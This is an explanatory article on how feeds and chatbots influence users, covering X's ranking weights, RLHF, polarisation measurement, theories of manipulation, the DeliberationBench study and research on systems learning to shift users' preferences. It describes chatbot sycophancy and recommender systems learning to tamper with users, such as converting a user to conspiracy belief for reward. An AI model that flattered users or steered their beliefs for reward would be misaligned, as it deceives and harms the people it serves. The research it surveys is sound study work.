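# How recommender systems and chatbots influence their users: polarisation, conspiracy beliefs, manipulation and responsibility

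## How do feeds and chatbots influence their users?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user, usually by predicting the user's reactions. Recommender systems determine what appears on the home screens of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), and which products and films Amazon and Netflix suggest. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that converses in ordinary language. People use chatbots for help with homework, code, medical worries and political questions. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Companies tune both recommender systems and chatbots using people's responses, and both can change what their users believe and want. Much of the research on this influence concerns whether feeds make political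 opponents dislike each other more, and whether chatbots can talk people into or out of conspiracy theories.

### Building a feed

The simplest feed is chronological. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and involves no prediction. Twitter long offered one beside its ranked feed. According to *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021), the ranked feed placed posts in decreasing order of their predicted value to the reader.

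Someone must define "value" before a system can predict it. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that the definition varies with the business, so a shop may count a recommendation as good if it leads to a purchase, while a news site may use clicks as a stand-in for relevance. Social platforms rely mostly on engagement, meaning recorded user reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

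X is the easiest platform to describe because it has published large parts of its ranking code, first in 2023 and several times since. In 2023 the company reported roughly 500 million posts a day, of which each user would see a handful. No system can examine all of them closely for every user, so X narrows them down in stages.

The first stage gathers candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the version of the code that X released in 2025 and found that opening the "For You" feed triggers a search for some 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers through about 35 separate sources. One technique sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of interest and looks for posts that match the user's own interests. Simple filters then discard duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older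 than 48 hours.

Next, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will like each remaining candidate, reply to it, repost it or react in some other way. The 2025 code covers 15 kinds of reaction. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) lists the kinds of information that went into Twitter's earlier models: the content of the post, the reader's past behaviour, the reactions that the author's earlier posts drew, and how often reader and author had interacted before. The company trains the models on records of what users did when they saw earlier posts. Nobody writes a rule that angry posts or cat videos should rise, so if they do, it is because the models learned that pattern from the records. Milano and colleagues note that once enough users have shared their data, a system can build a fairly accurate profile even of someone about whom it holds little.

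The third stage turns the predictions into one number. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

It then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, from choosing the weights, which is the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth.

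An example with invented probabilities shows how much that judgement matters. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. The second and third rows use weights that X has published.

| Weights | Score of post A | Score of post B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 | A |
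| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 (2023) | 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 | 0.02 + 0.675 = 0.695 | B |
| Like 0.5, reply 5 (August 2026) | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27 | B |

The users and forecasts are the same in every row. Post B ranks above post A if a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes, and in 2023 Twitter counted a reply as 27 likes. The formula also gives angry and friendly replies the same weight, which helps to explain the finding reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

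Post B's score in the second row is almost four times post A's, but that does not mean it will get four times as many readers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote about the 2023 release that how a score translates into reach depends on how users and the ranking interact over time, which only the company can measure. Narayanan also observed that no major platform had published its engagement formula before, and that even then the weights were not in the code. Twitter kept them in a separate file because it changed them so often.

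The weights still change. In the August 2026 weights, according to Social Media Today, copying a post's link to share it was worth about 20 points, or 40 likes. By December, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the public code, listed a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a tap on "not interested". If those figures are right, a 1% chance that the reader will tap "not interested" takes 0.56 points off a post's score, most of what a near-certain like would add.

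After scoring, the 2025 code by default multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. Finally, the system mixes in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

### From reactions back to the feed

How a user responds to one feed becomes training data for the next. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the cycle as behaviour → data → algorithm → exposure → behaviour. A feed influences people most directly by determining what they see, since few scroll far enough to reach the posts at the bottom. It also affects what people write, because they notice which posts draw a response and write more like them.

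Lerman worries about the quality of the data. Clicks and likes show what people did, which may differ from what they want on reflection, and quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones. On this account, a system can get steadily better at predicting what its users will do while serving them worse. Lerman offers this as a framework that ties together earlier findings. It would take separate evidence to show whether the loop makes people more hostile or more extreme.

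### Training a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that a company trains on a very large collection of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful or polite, or even to answer a question.

Human judgement enters at the next stage. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons the company trains a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual method sets the scores so that

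probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2)).

Raters would split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and would prefer an answer that scored one point higher about 73% of the time. The company then adjusts the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the original language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

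Companies have since added other signals. Some have a second AI model rate answers against a written list of principles. Many collect reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or compare how people use two versions of the product. Approval is a proxy, as a click is in a feed. A rater who cannot check a fact may well prefer the answer that sounds confident or agrees with the rater's own opinion. That preference can be one cause of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

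Feeds and chatbots both learn from reactions and adapt to the individual, but in different ways. A feed uses a user's history to predict how that user will react to each post. A chatbot's training mostly reflects the preferences of raters and users in general, and it normally ends before the conversation starts. The chatbot then adapts to the user through the text they have typed and, where the product has a memory, notes from earlier chats.

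The larger difference is who writes the material. A feed can only arrange what other people have posted, so it can't show a reader a good reply to a particular doubt about vaccines unless someone has already written one. A chatbot writes its own replies and can respond to each objection as the reader raises it, equally well whether it is defending a true claim or a false one. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as content written by humans.

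The two technologies have also begun to merge. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code can label each post with 13 annotations from Grok, the language model behind X's chatbot, and that the filters and the ranking use some of these annotations. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, telling investors that the company was working to merge language models with Facebook and Instagram's recommender systems.

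### Measuring polarisation and belief

"Polarisation" can mean issue polarisation or affective polarisation, and either can change without the other. Issue polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policy questions. Researchers might measure it by asking survey respondents to place themselves on a seven-point scale on immigration or taxes, then comparing the averages of the two political sides. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Two camps can hold similar views on taxes and still detest each other, and Lerman describes polarisation in the United States as increasingly affective.

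The standard measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the opposing party 30 has a gap of 50. A change in the gap doesn't show which feeling changed. It grows to 53 if the person cools towards opponents by three degrees, or if they warm to their own party by three degrees and feel no worse about opponents.

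Three degrees on a thermometer is hard to compare with a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. If the gap varies between respondents with an SD of 30 degrees, an increase of three degrees is an effect of 0.1 SD. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, while an effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. A weakness of this conversion is that it depends on the sample. Among people who are much alike, the SD is small, so the same three degrees look larger.

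Conspiracy belief is harder to measure. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of a powerful group, and some such explanations have turned out to be true, as with Watergate. Surveys therefore usually ask about specific claims that the evidence contradicts, such as that NASA staged the moon landings. Respondents rate their agreement or confidence, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Other questionnaires use general statements, such as that secret groups control world events, to measure a broader inclination to believe conspiracy theories, which may remain after a person gives up a particular theory.

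The scale also affects how a result sounds. If average confidence in a theory falls from 80 to 60 out of 100, belief has dropped by a quarter, but the typical respondent still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. All these measures are self-reports, and some people tick "agree" as a joke or to annoy the researcher, while others give the answer they think the researcher wants.

### Why experiments can show cause

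Suppose a survey finds that people who spend hours on a ranked feed are more hostile to their political opponents. The feed may have made them more hostile, but it is just as possible that hostile people enjoy political feeds and use them more, or that something else, such as a bitter election campaign, increases both hostility and feed use. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or education, but not for those they have not thought of.

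A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning users by chance, for example to a ranked or a chronological feed. The two groups will then be alike on average in age, party and temper, and in everything that nobody measured. Any later difference between them must come from the feed or from luck, and researchers can estimate how large a part luck is likely to have played. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of around 0.045 SD, so the experiment can only just detect a true effect of 0.1 SD. With 100 people in each group, chance typically produces a difference of around 0.14 SD, so the experiment would usually miss that effect, and a null result is only weak evidence that the feed has no effect.

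Technology companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests. They show different versions of a system to different groups of users, compare the responses and often keep the version that scores better. They have also used A/B tests to study the effects of ranking itself. The Twitter experiment behind *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* covered 5% of accounts, split into a treatment group with the ranked feed and a control group without it. Twitter did not train its ranking models on the control group's data, although it still checked the models' predictions against those users.

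That separation was only partial, as it is in most experiments on feeds. A user with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what does well in ranked feeds, and still argues with friends whose feeds are ranked. These experiments measure what happens when one person switches and everyone around them doesn't, so they cannot measure what would happen if a whole society switched.

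To capture how users influence one another, researchers have to assign entire groups rather than individuals. MusicLab, an older experiment that Lerman recounts, did this with songs by unknown artists. Participants in separate groups saw the same songs, ranked by earlier downloads within their own group. Different songs became hits in different groups, and a song's quality, measured among listeners who couldn't see download counts, poorly predicted its success. Users of a large social platform are much harder to divide this way because they follow and answer one another.

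## When does influence become manipulation?

A randomised experiment can show that a feed or a chatbot changed its users, but not whether it did so in a wrongful way. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which is influence through reasons or evidence that a person can examine and reject, and from coercion, which leaves the person no reasonable alternative. In ordinary speech, "manipulation" means influence that works in a wrongful way, but philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful. Some accounts would make an ordinary engagement-ranked feed manipulative, while others imply that a feed could manipulate only if somebody meant it to.

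### Five accounts and their counterexamples

On one popular view, influence becomes manipulation when it is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It counts an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This secrecy explains why manipulation seems worse than open argument, since nobody can resist or consent to an influence they don't know about.

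Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows one from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see what her father wants and how he is trying to get it, yet he seems to manipulate her. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, a marketing expert approaching thirty who had no plans for children. She recognises that the baby-product advertisements she keeps seeing online are targeted, but they still make her doubt her decision. Her case is less clear than Janice's, because Zaire may know that companies target women of her age without knowing what triggered a particular advertisement.

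Klenk also objects that requiring secrecy makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices, when he thinks it should depend on what the manipulator does. Suppose a car seller plays on two buyers' vanity in the same way, and only one of them notices. On Susser and colleagues' account, the seller manipulated the buyer who didn't notice and only tried to manipulate the other. One could amend the account to require only attempted concealment. It would then count the seller as manipulating both buyers, but it would still leave out Janice's father, who doesn't try to conceal anything.

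*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), treats hidden influence as one version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, the idea covers very little, because people still deliberate when someone nags them or makes them feel guilty. If "bypassing reason" instead means any non-rational influence, it covers far too much, including graphic warnings that tell smokers nothing new and smart clothes at a job interview. Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by proposing that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning to make it go wrong. Janice, for instance, does reason, but she reasons with the guilt her father supplies. Noggle worries that such proposals need to specify which reasons count, such as those the person recognises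 or those that really bear on the choice.

Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception beyond false beliefs. In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago fits this definition because he feeds Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The ideals are those the influencer accepts, so someone who sincerely passes on a false rumour is mistaken rather than manipulative. But some behaviour can seem manipulative without involving trickery, such as a teenager nagging a parent for a phone or a friend truthfully warning that they will sulk.

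Those cases suggest that manipulation works by pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise, without being convinced that it is the best course. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced the patient. Iago is a counterexample, since he can deceive Othello without putting any pressure on him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both induce a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. Emotional blackmail is a difficult case for this proposal, because giving in may not be a mistake if the friendship matters more than what the friend demands.

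Klenk looks instead at what the manipulator fails to care about. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if they

- aim to make another person do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there are to do, think or feel it.

Janice's father counts as a manipulator if he would have used guilt whether or not it showed her a good reason to stay at home. So does Iago and, more surprisingly, so does a politician (Moti Gorin's example) who gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk renames this attitude "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested sloppiness and many manipulators plan carefully.

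The indifference account of manipulation is too broad. It covers a job candidate who chooses a suit because it works, and parents, who often distract a small child because explaining would take too long. Klenk accepts that parents can count as manipulators and replies that manipulation is often permissible. That is consistent, but calling something manipulative then no longer implies that it is wrong, so we need a separate theory of which manipulation is wrong.

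### Manipulation that nobody intended

Most of these accounts were designed to describe manipulation by people, and they assume that the manipulator intends something. Noggle's 1996 manipulator aims to lead someone astray. Marcia Baron requires that the manipulator intend, perhaps unconsciously, to get the other person to do something, and have too little concern for them as someone who makes their own decisions. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) illustrates why requiring an intention is attractive. Alice has spent the evening scrolling through photographs of friends at parties and feels dissatisfied with her life. Her friend Brandon, who knows nothing of this, invites her to a concert, and she says yes because of her mood. His invitation influenced her when she was in a poor state to decide, but he didn't manipulate her.

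Now suppose that a platform's ranking model shows Alice an advertisement for the same concert, having learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. Graff considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm might have the missing intention. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions of their own, and a general wish to maximise revenue is not a wish to do so in a particular way. Perhaps none of the employees intended or even foresaw this effect. The claim that the algorithm itself has the intention is more controversial still. Graff concludes that "manipulation" is a poor basis for criticising feeds, and that critics should look at how feeds affect their users' autonomy.

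Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson would rather repair the concept, as they argue in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) and a shorter essay, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024). In the essay, they imagine an Instagram engineer who builds a system to show people videos and advertisements that interest them. After training, the system shows all kinds of users extremist videos calling for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified opponents keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this.

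Dropping intention from the definition would make too many things manipulative. Suppose that seeing a stranger who resembles his former partner makes Daniel, three months sober, suddenly desperate to drink. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a behaviour or feature counts as manipulation only if its tendency to produce such an influence partly explains why it is there. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, because it would look the same whatever effect it had on Daniel. But the extremist videos are on the screen partly because they keep people watching more than they would have rationally chosen to.

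Graff calls this a move in the right direction but objects that nobody can explain most outputs of a deep neural network, and that this shouldn't shield a company from criticism. The objection conflates two kinds of explanation. Engineers may be unable to trace how a network arrived at one recommendation but still know why it tends to make recommendations of that sort. For example, they could retrain the model without counting angry replies and see whether infuriating posts still reach the top. Only the company can run that test on its own feed, so outsiders may not learn the answer, but this lack of access to evidence would affect any account that depends on how a system works.

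A bigger difficulty for Pepp and colleagues is that a click on a video someone rationally wants to see and a click on one they can't resist look the same in the training data. The model learns only that a video gets clicks. Calling the result manipulation therefore requires separate evidence that a good share of those clicks were on videos people couldn't resist. The condition also fits a baby's cry, which presumably evolved because it moves adults before they think. Even so, the proposal solves the problem it was designed for, and Klenk has moved in the same direction, now looking at an influence's function instead of anyone's aim. A web page that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers intended. Both proposals leave open who is to blame, although Pepp and colleagues think that companies must take precautions before they release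 such systems.

### Autonomy and second-order desires

Graff instead treats harmful influence as a kind of negligence. On this view, influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. Similarly, a landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos does wrong regardless of whether they fall ill or what the landlord intended.

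For Graff, autonomy has two parts. People must be able to act on good reasons, and those reasons must fit their wider commitments. The second part covers cases that most accounts of manipulation miss. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead is reasonable and does no damage. But if her feed detects her insecurity evening after evening and each time offers her something popular to do, she may make a series of sensible choices and end up with a life that doesn't feel like hers. Graff supports this possibility with a Facebook document, leaked in 2017, according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "anxious". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. Graff presents such examples as illustrations and concedes that findings on social media and self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive, so it has yet to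 be shown that feeds do this on a large scale.

On an older view, autonomy depends only on what goes on inside the person. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. On this view, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. Lerman makes a similar argument about clicks. Brown also argues that a recommendation can help people understand themselves by prompting them to ask whether it suits them, provided they can find out why the system made it.

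A system could pass Frankfurt's test by changing the second-order desires as well. Graff raises this problem with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she was raised to. Her desires agree perfectly, but it would still be strange to call her autonomous. Tests that appeal to good reasons can go wrong by holding people to an ideal that nobody meets. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that habit and surroundings shape even decisions that feel like one's own. A fair test would compare people who use a feed with the same people in ordinary life, with its usual distractions.

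### Three cases

Three invented cases show how far the accounts diverge.

- **The angering feed.** A platform trains its feed on replies, and the feed learns that a certain user replies most to posts that infuriate them. Nobody at the company planned this.
- **The flattering chatbot.** A user asks about a weak business plan, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. It learned to do so because raters preferred answers that praised them.
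- **The correcting chatbot.** A user thinks that NASA staged the moon landings. The chatbot answers each objection with accurate evidence, and the user changes their mind.

The table sets aside the requirement of intention. With it, the accounts that need a manipulator with an aim would clear all three systems.

| Account | Angering feed | Flattering chatbot | Correcting chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
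| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, unless the user can easily find out why the posts appear | Yes, if the user takes the praise for an honest opinion | No |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No, the user still deliberates | No, the user reasons from a false premise | No |
| Trickery | Only if the anger is unwarranted | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No, unless it nags |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Depends on its training |
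| Explanation (Pepp and colleagues) | Yes, if the anger gets around the user's judgement | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Risk to autonomy (Graff) | Wrong, if the risk was predictable | Wrong, if the risk was predictable | No |

On Klenk's account, whether the correcting chatbot is manipulative depends on what its developer rewarded. It is not manipulative if the developer rewarded it for giving users good evidence. But if the developer rewarded it for changing minds by any means, and accurate evidence happened to work best, the chatbot is like Gorin's politician, and an identical conversation counts as manipulative. This is hard to accept as a description of the conversation, because the user got reasons they could examine and reject. It makes more sense as a warning about the system, which would have used falsehoods on the next topic if they had worked better there.

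Whether the angering feed is manipulative depends largely on whether the anger is deserved. A post about a real scandal ought to make people angry, so it is not manipulative on a trickery account. But a hundred such posts chosen from thousands might give the user a false idea of how common scandals are, so the selection could be manipulative even if no single post is. The flattering chatbot is the closest to a clear case of manipulation, though its flattery can be innocent if the user has asked for encouragement and knows not to treat the praise as an honest assessment.

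Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, conclude from disagreements like these that no definition will capture everything people call manipulation. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence led someone to call it manipulative, and whether that feature is objectionable. Lawmakers have to decide which influences to prohibit, as the EU has done in its AI Act, and Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is good enough for this.

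### Four things to measure

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) leaves the definition of manipulation open and identifies four features that one might include in it, each hard to measure: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A behaviour has a training incentive if it raises the score that training maximises, whether or not anyone wanted it. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing causal diagrams of a system and its users. But a language model may also pick up manipulative phrases by imitating text from the internet, so checking for incentives isn't enough to rule out manipulation. A system also may not act on an incentive, because it may have had too little data or training to learn the behaviour.

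Carroll and colleagues define intent without reference to a mind, which avoids part of Graff's problem. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. One proposed test is whether the system had alternatives and whether, by its own model of the world, the action it chose was at least as good as any of them. But language models and many other systems don't keep such a model in a form we can read directly. It may be easier to change what the system's actions achieve and watch whether it adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence over the user.

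Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking users, because they are often wrong about how a system works, and a question such as "Did the feed try to make you angry?" encourages them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well users understand the system, although even its designers may not understand it fully.

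On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person overall if and only if the person would have been better off without it. Applying this definition to a platform means comparing users with how they would have been without it, rather than with how they were when they joined. People change without any platform, often for the better, for instance by following the news. Suppose that a user's support for a carbon tax is 4 out of 10 when they join a platform and 7 a year later. If it would have reached 6 anyway, the platform accounts for only one of the three points. Carroll and colleagues call the change that would have happened anyway a "natural shift". A randomised experiment can estimate the average natural shift from the group without the system, but not the natural shift of a particular person.

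Even with a perfect estimate of natural shifts, researchers could measure how much a system influenced someone but not whether the influence was harmful. The moon-landing sceptic would probably have kept believing in the hoax without the chatbot. Correcting them moved them far from their natural path, but it benefited them. To separate good changes from bad ones, researchers need a standard for how opinions ought to change.

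### A standard from human deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard for benign influence from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about them. If chatbots move opinions in the same directions as the polls do, Hewitt and colleagues take that as initial evidence that the chatbots' influence is benign.

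They used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and the behaviour of AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, while the control group talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted about ten minutes, and the chatbots were not told to persuade.

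About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on those about AI. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations, a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for those on AI). The control group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

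Deliberation in the polls reduced polarisation, bringing Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on average, while the chatbot conversations left the gap almost unchanged (+0.03, not significantly different from zero). The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although that rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test it.

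If sycophancy is the reason, it exposes a weakness in the benchmark, which compares average changes. A chatbot that tells everyone they are right might move a supporter from 7 to 8 and an opponent from 3 to 2, and the average would stay at 5. The benchmark's main score could therefore miss a flattering chatbot's influence. The score also doesn't measure how a chatbot changed minds, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, and a made-up statistic can push opinion in the same direction as a sound argument.

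The polls themselves also have limits. Someone has to choose the briefing materials, all the participants were American, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They recommend investigating large differences between a chatbot and a poll case by case before counting them against the model, because the chatbot may have better information than participants in an old poll had.

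## Can a system learn to change its users without anyone intending it?

A system rewarded for predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but its score also rises if its users become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that a system causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts and so changes the data it later receives. But a feed's inputs come from its users, so the change may be a preference shift, meaning a change in what a user wants or believes that is caused by using the system.

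Training rewards a system for changing its users if the change raises the system's score, whether or not the engineers intended it. Whether the change raises the score depends largely on how many future clicks the score includes.

### A worked example

Suppose a feed shows a user one post at a time. Neutral posts earn an average of 0.5 clicks each. The first provocative post earns only 0.4, but it changes the user, who from then on clicks on provocative posts at a rate of 0.8. If the training adds up the clicks over H steps, called the horizon, the totals are

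neutral posts = 0.5 × H

provocative posts = 0.4 + 0.8 × (H − 1).

| Horizon | Neutral | Provocative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 steps | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 steps | 5.0 | 7.6 |

A system trained to maximise only the next click would keep showing neutral posts. One trained to maximise clicks over ten steps would get far more by provoking the user, and it could learn this by trial and error without representing "provocation" or "opinion". Many systems have no fixed cut-off and instead give each step a fixed fraction of the previous step's weight. In this example, provocative posts yield a higher weighted total of clicks whenever that fraction is above a quarter.

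The table assumes that the first provocative post is certain to change the user. Suppose instead that it does so with probability p, and that later posts get no second chance. Over ten steps, the answer then depends on what happens with the users who didn't change:

- If the system can tell who they are and goes back to showing them neutral posts, provocation pays when p is above about 4%.
- If it can't tell and keeps showing them provocative posts, which they click on at 0.4, p must be above 28%.
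- If they leave the platform in disgust, p must be above 64%.

A system that can recognise susceptible users can therefore profit from changing them even when they are rare.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version for a user who can be in one of two states and can't return from the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy will change the user, because the loss from making the change occurs once and the gain recurs at every step. In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy post at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100, so converting him gives a positive total reward over any horizon longer than two steps.

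### Posts, user states and clicks

A causal influence diagram can help identify such incentives without knowledge of the algorithm's details. In this graph, squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for other relevant factors. An arrow into a square means that the system has information about the node at the arrow's start when it makes that decision. Any other arrow means that the first node affects the second.

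For a feed over two steps, the first square is the choice of a post. An arrow leads from it to a diamond, the first click. The user's current state, a circle that includes their interests, mood and opinions, also has an arrow to that click. With only these arrows, the system can do no better than match posts to the user as they are. But the post can also affect the user's state at the next step, which affects the next click. That adds a longer path:

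first post → user's later state → second click

The path means the system may have an incentive to influence the user's later state. Tom Everitt and colleagues called this an instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Informally, a system has one over a variable if controlling that variable is a means to more reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) frames this as whether the system's effect on the user's opinions would matter to its reward if the system could choose that effect separately from all its others. A diagram allows for the incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from a decision through the variable to a reward, but the arrows alone don't show that the incentive exists in a particular case. If the changed user in the example clicked at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the diagram would be the same, but the system would gain nothing by changing them.

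The user's state also has to be separate from the platform's record of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One clicked out of interest in politics, and the other because friends appeared in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics.

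Kasirzadeh and Evans use the diagram to define user tampering. A system can learn to tamper if affecting the user's hidden state would increase its expected reward. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations never changed users. This definition doesn't depend on whether an algorithm can intend anything. Researchers could test for tampering in a simulation by training the system again on users who cannot change and comparing the two sets of recommendations.

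### Simulated feeds

Krueger and colleagues used a small game in 2020 to show that rewarding a system only for the next click may not reliably prevent it from learning to change its users. At each step, a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more immediately, while cooperating adds a full point to the next step's reward. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it corresponds to giving up a click now for a more profitable user later. Because the training counted only the immediate reward, the learners should always have defected, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

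The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 points a step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection favoured cooperators even though each learner's training ignored the future. Something similar could happen at a company that trains its ranking models on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version does best in a month-long A/B test.

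Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it often also received the reward for having cooperated one step earlier, and it wrongly attributed that reward to its current action.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. In the simulation, showing an article increased the reader's interest in its topic, and types of reader who liked what they saw came back more often. Adding selection made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. A system can therefore make its audience more predictable by driving some people away, without changing anyone's mind. The researchers built both kinds of change into the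 simulation, so they found only that the training method can increase them.

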